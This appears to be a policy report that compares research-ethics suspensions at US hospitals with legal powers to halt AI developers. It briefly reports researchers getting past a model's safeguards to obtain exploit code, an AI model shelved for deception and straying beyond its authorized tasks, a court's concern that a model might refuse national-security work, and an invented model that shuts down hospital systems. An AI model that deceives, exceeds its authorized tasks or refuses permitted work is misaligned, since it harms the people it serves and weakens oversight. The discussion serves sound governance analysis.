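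In *Focus of findings lost in media spotlight* (2001), Robert Nelson, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, drew two practical lessons from the same letter, and following either might have stopped the hexamethonium study. He already searched medical databases himself when he reviewed a protocol, and planned to make this a formal policy. He also preferred to assume that an unapproved drug needed an application to the FDA unless the researcher could show otherwise.

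Defenders of the inspections can also reply that an auditor who arrives months later has little to rely on except records. At Hopkins the records revealed a real failure, since the boards had voted in blocks on studies they had mostly not discussed. But in New York the minutes could not have shown that researchers were taking people off antidepressants without approval. The participants' own files were more revealing, because auditors could compare them with the entry criteria. An office would protect people better by checking more of those files, even if its minutes were a little worse.

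### Patients who could not start, and studies that ran late

A suspension most directly harms people who were about to join a trial. The exception for people already enrolled did not cover them. Someone at one of the suspended institutions told Black that participants had flown in from other countries and learned on arrival that they could not start. Others were waiting for experimental drugs.

These patients did not clearly lose out, because the trials were testing whether the experimental drugs were better. Some patients missed a treatment that would have helped them, while others avoided one that would have made them worse. Delays more clearly harm future patients, because trial results arrive later, including findings that a common treatment is harmful. The three-day suspension probably made little difference to them. The 567-day suspension in New York, which stopped 417 studies, could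 have made a large difference, but nobody seems to have established how many of those studies ended early or what they would have found.

The pharmacologist Steven Belknap thought suspensions could even make participants less safe. He told Relias Media that they "simply shift research subjects to other sites", many with worse IRBs. This could well happen during a long suspension, since a drug company can recruit elsewhere, but a three-day suspension is unlikely to shift many participants. Michael Susko, who led a group that campaigned to protect research participants, thought institutions should "take the medicine now". He argued that if they reformed, they would have no trouble finding volunteers later.

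For the slower cost of review itself, Hyman collected several striking figures:

- In an observational study of 43 veterans' clinics, staff spent about 4,700 hours over 19 months just on getting approval. The median wait was 268 days and the longest was 798.
- In another study, getting seven more boards to approve a protocol took 18 months and 17% of the research budget, after the first board had already approved it.
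- When many boards reviewed a study designed to qualify for expedited review, one exempted it, 31 insisted on full review and one rejected it. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

These cases are probably worse than average, because researchers found them worth writing about. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* looked at wider evidence and concluded that the burden was real but that nobody could validly estimate its size. The one exception was research at several sites, where review by many local boards was likely to be burdensome. Since 2020, HHS has required a single IRB for most such research that it supports, which should reduce the duplication.

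### Defensive review and the spread to low-risk research

Hyman argues that review boards grow ever more cautious because they face little opposing pressure when they go too far. If a study kills someone, the board that approved it faces lawsuits, headlines and perhaps a federal inspection. Blocking a useful study at most annoys a researcher, who will need the board's approval again next year, and the patients who would have benefited never find out.

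Institution-wide suspensions make the asymmetry worse, because a board's mistake can stop thousands of unrelated studies. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues, 2007) describes the fear that a whole university could lose its federal funding over one researcher's breach. Given that risk, an administrator might reasonably demand repeated revisions of a harmless questionnaire. Babb's "hypercompliance" is much the same behaviour, described from the administrators' perspective.

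Some of the results are absurd. *From Oversight to Overkill* (Strahan, 2023), a review of a book by the physician Simon Whitney, retells Whitney's example of an IRB manual on treadmill studies. According to the manual, a participant might fall and get a black eye, which might lead the police to arrest him for a brutal local crime. Hyman reprints cases collected by the American Association of University Professors. One board told a linguist that members of a tribe without writing had to read and sign a consent form. Another told a white doctoral student not to interview Black doctoral students about their career expectations because this might traumatize them.

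Much of this research had no federal funding. At the University of Chicago, nearly 80% of the projects before the social science board had private funding, personal funding or none. Such disputes continue. In *Silencing Scholarship*, the legal group NCLA discusses a lawsuit against the University of Tennessee's IRB, which NCLA says barred an anthropology student from interviewing people about the abuse of domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. NCLA is campaigning against IRBs' power over such research, so the university may well describe the case differently.

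Bernard Schwetz, who ran OHRP in the mid-2000s, blamed the institutions. In *Is the problem overregulation or one of overinterpretation by IRBs?*, he said that researchers who complained about the regulations were very often objecting to somebody's overinterpretation of them, which usually came from fear of being sued. OHRP has made a similar point about consent forms, which it has long wanted institutions to simplify, according to *OHRP letters focus on informed consent issues*.

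Schwetz was right that the Common Rule never required a signature from people who can't write, but OHRP's enforcement is partly why universities overinterpreted the rule. If OHRP cites universities for leaving a risk out of a consent form but never for listing too many, the forms will get longer whatever its guidance recommends.

Duke's leaders proposed a remedy soon after their own suspension. Ralph Snyderman and Edward Holmes wrote in the journal Science in January 2000 that the rules had become too complex, hard to interpret and sometimes redundant, according to Duke Health's *Federal Oversight of Clinical Trials Needs to be Simplified to Increase Effectiveness*. Duke's board had examined 400 protocols in 1974 and was now reviewing about 2,200 a year. They wanted:

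- one federal agency to oversee all clinical research, whoever paid for it;
- a single set of regulations;
- a way for institutions to get their procedures approved in advance;
- certification of IRB members and investigators, and accreditation of institutions;
- payment for the cost of oversight as part of research funding.

They also pointed out that boards had to review grant applications before anyone knew whether they would be funded. Fewer than a third of applications succeeded, so two-thirds of that work was wasted. A quick first look, with full review only for studies likely to get funding, would have saved time without exposing anyone to more risk.

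Duke had an obvious interest in blaming its failings on a confusing system. It had known for months what OPRR wanted, and changing the regulations would not have given its board a quorum. Still, advance approval of procedures was a good way to address the uncertainty that Babb thinks drove much of the later hiring.

### The intensive-care checklist

The best-known dispute over low-risk research also involved Johns Hopkins. Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Hopkins, led a project in more than 100 intensive-care units in Michigan to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into large veins. Staff followed five standard precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic. The units tracked their infection rates, and in 2006 Pronovost's team reported that the rates had fallen by up to two-thirds.

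A Hopkins IRB had treated the project as exempt from full review. After a complaint, OHRP decided in 2007 that it was research on people and Hopkins should have reviewed it as such. Data collection stopped. After a public outcry, OHRP announced in February 2008 that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist without IRB approval, because they were now using it only to care for patients. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent.

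OHRP objected to the precautions being studied without the required review, not to the precautions themselves, and it did not suspend the university's assurance. Kristina Borror, its compliance chief, had told Relias Media a few years earlier that doctors might think of their work as innovation, but "if they are collecting data on outcomes, then it is research." A hospital could therefore introduce a checklist without review as long as it didn't study whether the checklist worked, which gives hospitals a reason to avoid such studies.

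In OHRP's defence, the review it wanted would have been light for a single hospital, where one experienced board member could have approved the study and waived consent within days. But the project covered dozens of hospitals, and the veterans' clinics had shown how long local boards could take to review a harmless study. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research*, published the same month that OHRP backed down, warned that boards' varying and sometimes unnecessary standards could impede research on better care in this way.

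It is unclear whether the dispute led to any deaths. Staff at the Michigan hospitals could keep washing their hands and using the antiseptic while OHRP and Hopkins argued. If patients were harmed, they were more likely to be at hospitals elsewhere, which might have copied the project sooner without the dispute.

OHRP's complaint about the SUPPORT trial of premature infants concerned a much greater danger. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites randomly assigned infants to higher or lower oxygen levels, all within professional guidelines. According to GAO, fewer infants in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more died. In 2013, OHRP found that the lead site's consent forms had left out these risks.

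The trial's lead site was the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where OPRR had restricted the assurance in 2000, partly over consent. This one disputed case is a reason not to assume that the earlier sanction worked, though it can't show that it failed. OHRP issued its finding four years after the trial ended, too late to help any parent decide whether to enroll a baby. The trial probably saved lives, because it led pediatricians to change their guidelines to favour higher oxygen levels. If a rule had stopped the trial, doctors would have kept using the more dangerous levels without knowing that they were more dangerous.

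### Whitney's claim that oversight costs more lives than it saves

Whitney makes the broadest case against this kind of enforcement in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023). He discusses his main examples in the External Medicine Podcast's *Simon Whitney, MD, JD*, including the checklist, the federal crackdown of the late 1990s and ISIS-2, a huge trial of heart attack treatments. Strahan writes that overzealous oversight delayed ISIS-2 by more than a year, and Whitney estimates that 6,000 people died because of the delay.

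The estimate of 6,000 deaths assumes that the treatment works, which it did. It also assumes that oversight caused the whole delay and that doctors would have adopted the treatment as soon as the results appeared, so that a year's delay in the trial meant a year's delay in treating patients. If the treatment saves one patient in 20, 6,000 deaths means that 120,000 people missed it. If only half of them would have received it in the first year, the estimate drops to 3,000 deaths.

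Even if one trial's paperwork led to only 3,000 deaths, IRBs would have to prevent 100 deaths a year for 30 years to make up for them. Deaths like Ellen Roche's are rare, but they are rare in a system that has IRBs, so their rarity doesn't show that IRBs couldn't prevent that many. Nobody knows how many dangerous studies boards have improved, or how many such studies were never proposed because researchers expected a refusal. Hyman wrote that there was "no empirical evidence" of any benefit from IRBs. Since nobody had a good way to measure the benefit, the lack of evidence was a weak reason to think there was none.

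The example is also weak evidence about the suspensions, because ISIS-2 published its results in 1988, ten years before OPRR began halting research at whole institutions. At most it shows the harm from ordinary review and consent rules. To blame the suspensions for similar deaths, Whitney would need to show that they slowed review boards and that the extra delay held up effective treatments. Babb's interviews support the first claim. The second is plausible, given how many trials there are, but it lacks even a rough estimate.

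Some defenders of enforcement would refuse to weigh lives saved against lives lost. Roche did not agree to die for other people's benefit, and a researcher who hides a risk from a volunteer wrongs her even if the study saves thousands. On this view, a delay that leads to deaths is a serious loss, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use people without their knowledge. Carome thinks that OHRP's enforcement has become far too weak.

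The two sides disagree less about what boards should spend their time on. According to City Journal, Whitney would have boards skip routine, low-risk research and concentrate on experiments with significant risk, and would not normally let them approve a study likely to cause serious injury or death. If the overloaded boards of 1998 had dropped the questionnaires, they would have had more time for the drug trials. Under Whitney's plan, the hexamethonium study would still have needed a full review. OHRP would also still have needed a way to deal with a university whose boards approved such studies without discussing them.

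## Laws and agreements that could stop an AI developer's work

Several authorities in the United States and the European Union can stop part of an AI developer's work, but as of December 2026 none has power over developers that matches OHRP's power over a hospital. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, and the Pentagon can refuse to use a company's products. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers, but none of their bills is law.

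Five questions help to compare these powers with an institution-wide suspension:

1. Does the power reach the whole company or one model?
2. Does it reach training and the company's own use of its models, or only their release to customers?
3. Can officials act at once, without a court?
4. Can they lift the halt on stated conditions?
5. Has anyone used it?

The second question matters because a company can run a new model on its own systems long before selling it. A stolen model, or one that escapes its developer's control, could do harm without ever going on sale.

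### The order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners received it. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

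The letter came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It later reported that every model it tried, including older and weaker ones, could write the same code. If that is right, the order did little to limit what attackers could do. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also tested rival companies' models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

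Commerce could act this fast because export rules let it send an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce doesn't need a court order or public notice to send one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

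The law probably doesn't reach that far. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that customers never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They only send questions and get answers. This is much like using cloud computing, which Commerce has classed as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number of the original's answers. However, the rules don't count sharing a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

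Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But he also noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which was why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the courts may never settle the point.

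The halt lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and fix them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

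Like the halts at Duke and Johns Hopkins, this one got a fast response. OHRP had told Hopkins in detail what to fix, but Anthropic complained that Commerce's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had to negotiate with the government to find out what would satisfy it.

The order stopped two products, but Anthropic could still train new models. Foreign employees also lost access, which affected work inside the company. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

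Officials can also get results by asking. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously because a competitor had just lost its two best models.

### Excluding a company from government work

The assurance gives OHRP power because hospitals want federal research money. Government purchasing can give officials similar power over a company that sells to the government, and the Pentagon has used that power against Anthropic.

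Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later disagreed over its terms, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

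The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

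Unlike the export order, the exclusion covers the whole company, but its only effect is that Anthropic loses customers. Anthropic can still train models, use them and sell them to anyone else. The main AI safety bill in Congress puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a company that size, a $200 million contract is less than 4% of that revenue, although losing contractors' business would add to the damage. A hospital that loses its assurance is much worse off, because the federal government pays for so much of its research.

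A government could also use such a power to punish a developer for its opinions. The dispute in this case began when Anthropic asked for tighter limits on the use of its models, and one judge concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticism. OHRP's suspensions were controversial, but nobody seriously suggested that it had halted research at Hopkins because of the university's opinions.

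### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has the clearest power now in force to remove a model for safety reasons. It acts through its AI Office under the EU's AI Act, which has special rules for general-purpose models. Four articles matter here:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. European Commission's *Article 91* explains that each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
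- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts and access to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
- Article 93 lets it ask the company to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company that refuses, up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

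These powers roughly escalate. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", though it doesn't have to, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action. The European Commission's *Article 93* mentions an evaluation only in connection with requests to reduce a risk, so it doesn't clearly require one before a withdrawal. In practice the Commission would probably want one, because the company could challenge its decision in court.

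The Commission doesn't need a court's permission first. But a company could refuse to withdraw a model and risk the fine, which might cost it less than losing all its European customers. A suspended hospital can't make that choice because the sanction cuts off the money directly.

The power to withdraw applies to one model at a time and only to the EU market. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". An American company could therefore lose the right to sell a model in France and still train it, use it internally and sell it in the United States. A request to reduce a risk might affect more of the company's internal work, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them against theft.

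The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only on 2 August 2026, and there is no public sign that it has used them to withdraw a model. In November 2025 it proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not these enforcement powers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. California therefore receives information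 about work that the EU's power to withdraw a model doesn't cover.

However, it can't order that work to stop. The attorney general can only sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Developers can also comply without saying much about their practices. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complied by publishing a bare, general description of its practices. Bullock, who works for the research group LawAI, saw no realistic way for California to make the company provide more.

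New York's RAISE Act is law but takes effect only in January 2027. Its transparency rules are much like California's, though New York's Department of Financial Services can add some rules that might require more detail. The act doesn't let officials halt a developer's work either. Illinois also requires audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient, much as a commercial IRB might with the companies that pay it.

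### The FRONTIER Act

Rozenshtein and Bullock both concluded from the June order that Congress should set out a proper legal process for stopping a dangerous model. The main attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other House members introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary the power that most resembles a suspension. According to BillTrack50's summary, the Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the EU's power to withdraw a model, this would apply to a model still in training. The bill's text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing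 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve, for example, help with making a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

The threshold for an emergency order is high. In 1999 OPRR halted research at Duke because the university's review board was failing, without citing any imminent danger to participants. An AI developer with equally poor safety reviews might not meet that threshold until it had built something extremely dangerous.

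For less urgent problems, the bill relies on inspections. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator. The evaluator would report to the developer and the government at least every six months, covering internal use as well as released models. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, much like the test an IRB applies to a study. The evaluator would have a strong reason to be candid, because it could lose its licence if the developer's models later proved inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy.

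The consequences for a developer that ignored its evaluator are less clear. Bullock criticized an earlier draft because it penalized developers for failing to hire an auditor but had no obvious penalty for rejecting the auditor's advice. The July text refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that its sponsors accepted the criticism.

The bill also has a requirement that slightly resembles an assurance. A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and contains no commitments about safety. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of yearly AI spending for even the smallest developer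 covered. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, but the company could satisfy the order by filing the statement.

Another weakness is that the bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and officials could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover them.

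### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but would make a model harder to block. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with Commerce but not need a licence.

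The draft infuriated safety advocates, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said it made him "viscerally angry". Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that would override some state AI laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc reports no similar promise about the court requirement.

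Anthropic's experience is the best argument for involving a court. Within five months, the government excluded the company from defence work, in a way that one judge found retaliatory, and switched off two of its models with a letter that gave no details. A judge would have asked for the evidence. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, so a hearing need not cause a long delay.

But evidence of an imminent catastrophe is hard to get, and the developer would hold most of it. If Hopkins had been able to insist on such a hearing in July 2001, OHRP could have proved that the review boards were failing, but it would have struggled to prove that any of the remaining studies was about to kill someone, so it would probably have lost under a test like the one in Anthropic's draft.

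Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on another AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described it as still unfinished in September. Newsquawk, citing the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that the senators came close to agreement but that disputes with Anthropic delayed it. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

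The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is not law but would go much further than any of these. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would apply to careful and careless developers alike, so it would not give any one company a reason to improve its internal compliance office.

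### The five questions answered

| Power | Whole company or one model? | Training and internal use, or only release? | At once, without a court? | Lifted on stated conditions? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence order (in force; authority disputed) | Named models | Access by foreign nationals, including staff; not training as such | Yes | Lifted after Anthropic made commitments, but with no published conditions at the start | Yes, 12–30 June 2026 |
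| Supply chain risk designation (in force; disputed in court) | Whole company | Neither; only use by the Pentagon and in its contractors' Pentagon work | Yes | Unclear | Yes, against Anthropic in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 (in force) | One model | Withdrawal covers only the EU market; other measures may reach further | Yes, though courts can review it | The Commission can accept binding commitments instead | No known withdrawal |
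| California's SB 53 (in force) | No power to halt either | Developers report on internal use, but the state can't stop it | No; the attorney general sues for fines | No halt to lift | No halt possible |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | No power to halt either | Neither | No | No halt to lift | No halt possible |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Both development and deployment | Yes, by emergency order | Unclear | No |
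| Anthropic's draft (not law) | One model | Release or use | No; Commerce must persuade a court | Unclear | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | All developers of the banned systems | Development as well as release | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The US government has used two of these powers, export controls and purchasing rules, against the same AI developer. Congress designed neither of them to make AI safer. The FRONTIER Act is the only proposal that would let officials stop one developer's training quickly, and they could do so only if a catastrophe were imminent.

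### Restraint without legal force

Companies sometimes hold back a model without being ordered to. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

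A strong internal compliance office is supposed to lead to decisions like this one. OpenAI's own staff found a fault, and the company canceled a planned release because of it. It did so without a federal suspension, although it had seen what happened to Anthropic in June and may have wanted to avoid the same treatment. OpenAI gave up fairly little, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its leaders could have overruled the safety staff, and no US law would have stopped them from releasing the model. The canceled release is also little evidence of whether the company kept using the model internally.

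Outside evaluators now work within Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the team has six people and that the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

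Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic's managers could keep using a model even if METR concluded that it was too dangerous to use. The external monitors at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had more power, because their reports could lead to a halt in enrollment.

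The evaluators could still discourage that choice. A damning report might alarm customers, investors and Congress, and could give Commerce or the European Commission the evidence they would need to act. This depends on the companies continuing to give the evaluators access. After the June order, Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, with staff and computing power to help test them, but it described the industry standard it hoped to build as "voluntary".

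## What an equivalent suspension of an AI developer would need

The 2001 order against Johns Hopkins had seven parts: a permission that OHRP could withdraw, a trigger, findings about the whole review system, a scope, exceptions, conditions for restarting, and later reports. A government could create a similar sanction for an AI developer. Congress would have to create the permission first, and the conditions for restarting should be stricter than they were at Hopkins.

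An invented company, Larkfield, can show how the parts would fit together. It trains frontier models, sells access to them and uses them to write its own software. One of its models manages computer networks for hospitals. After an update, the model mistakes hospital software for an attack and shuts it down, and nine hospitals lose their medication records for 11 hours. Two patients die after receiving the wrong drugs. Larkfield's licence requires a review team to examine every update before anyone uses it, but nobody examined this one.

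### A permission to withdraw

OHRP could stop research at Hopkins by suspending its assurance. A real American developer needs no similar permission to train a model. Researchers have suggested several permissions that a regulator could take away:

- **A licence to train or release models.** Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare this with nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.
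- **Protection from lawsuits.** Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers. A certified developer would not be liable when other people misused its models, but the private body could revoke this protection.
- **Computing power.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that need a digital key to run at full capacity. Each key would allow a set amount of computation and then expire. An older proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), would let a regulator order cloud companies to stop supplying a customer that broke the rules.

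The licence is the closest equivalent to an assurance. Losing its protection from lawsuits would make Larkfield's work riskier but wouldn't stop it, and an order to cloud companies wouldn't affect a developer with its own data centres. Expiring keys could help enforce a licence, and the regulator could issue a small allowance for work it wanted to continue. But the keys would work only on chips designed to check for them.

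Like the assurance, the licence should depend on a written promise, and Larkfield should not write that promise alone. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, which gives ARI a good reason to want outside standards. ARI's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the government set minimum standards for developers' safety rules, and each company would name an officer responsible for them.

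Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive in US courts, even if freedom of speech protects some AI software. But they think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old one. They also worry that ordinary procedures are too slow. An agency that wanted to ask developers a new set of questions could wait up to 208 days for approval, or 268 if one adds up every step Mark and Scher list. Congress would need to exempt the regulator from some of these procedures, or its safety requirements would always be out of date.

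### The trigger

Ellen Roche's death brought OHRP's inspectors to Hopkins, but the suspension depended mostly on what they found there. The two deaths in the Larkfield case should also lead to an immediate inspection. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance which events count as incidents and promptly report them to a government agency, which would contain the damage. The regulator would need the final say on the list of incidents, since Larkfield would have an interest in keeping it short. Under ARI's plan, a whistle-blower's report could also prompt an inspection before anyone died.

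Officials might need to stop the hospital model before they knew why it had failed. ARI would let them do this at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

That test works better for a dangerous model than for a failing review system. If Larkfield withdraws the hospital model on the first evening, the imminent danger may be over, even if nobody has reviewed many of Larkfield's other updates. The regulator therefore needs a second ground for acting, such as serious and repeated failure to carry out the reviews the licence requires. OPRR halted research at Duke for much the same reason, without citing any injury.

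Since halting a whole company is drastic, the regulator should normally try milder penalties first. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests extra testing for a borderline model, stricter monitoring for a repeat offender, and suspension and large fines for major violations. Suppose Larkfield's regulator had found two missed reviews eight months before the deaths and ordered monthly reports, which the company then filed late. The regulator could then show that it had tried something less severe.

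### Findings about the system

An investigation limited to the software fault would miss the main problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a method for finding technical, organizational and contextual causes. At Larkfield, the technical cause was the model's mistake about the hospital program. The organizational cause was that a product manager could send out an update without the review team's approval. One contextual cause was that some hospitals had kept no paper copies of their medication records.

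Larkfield shouldn't be the only one to investigate. EU rules require developers to examine their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some developers have no specific duty to report the results. OHRP also usually asks institutions to investigate themselves, and the New York institute's first report left out the tapering of ten participants. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the arrangement in aviation, where airlines, their regulator and crash investigators belong to separate organizations. It argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicize them.

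To find out whether Larkfield routinely skipped reviews, inspectors could draw 10 of its last 400 updates at random. Suppose four of them went into use before anyone had reviewed them. If the company had skipped only one review in 20, the chance of finding four or more in the sample would be less than 1 in 1,000. The inspectors then check all 400 and find that 170 went into use without prior review.

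They should also find out why. OHRP told Hopkins that the medical school had too much research for two review boards and needed more professional and clerical staff. If Larkfield has six reviewers for 400 updates, and product managers can overrule them, the regulator should require changes to both the staffing and the managers' power to overrule reviewers.

### What stops and what continues

A ban on selling the hospital model would leave most of the danger in place, because Larkfield could keep using unreviewed models to write its software and develop their successors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that many rules assume a product becomes risky when it reaches the market. Outsiders also get far less information about models that only a company's own staff use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the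 law should regulate large developers as a whole rather than particular models or uses.

The order should therefore cover everything that relies on the failed review system, but nothing more. If Larkfield's parent company also owned a search engine with separate staff and separate reviews, the search engine could keep operating. OHRP similarly exempted Hopkins's School of Public Health, which did not share the suspended assurance.

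| Activity at Larkfield | During the suspension | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training new frontier models | Stops; engineers save unfinished models | Larkfield can't show that it would review them properly |
| Internal use of unreviewed models, including for AI research | Stops | They could do harm without ever going on sale |
| New releases and new customers | Stop | The equivalent of enrolling new participants |
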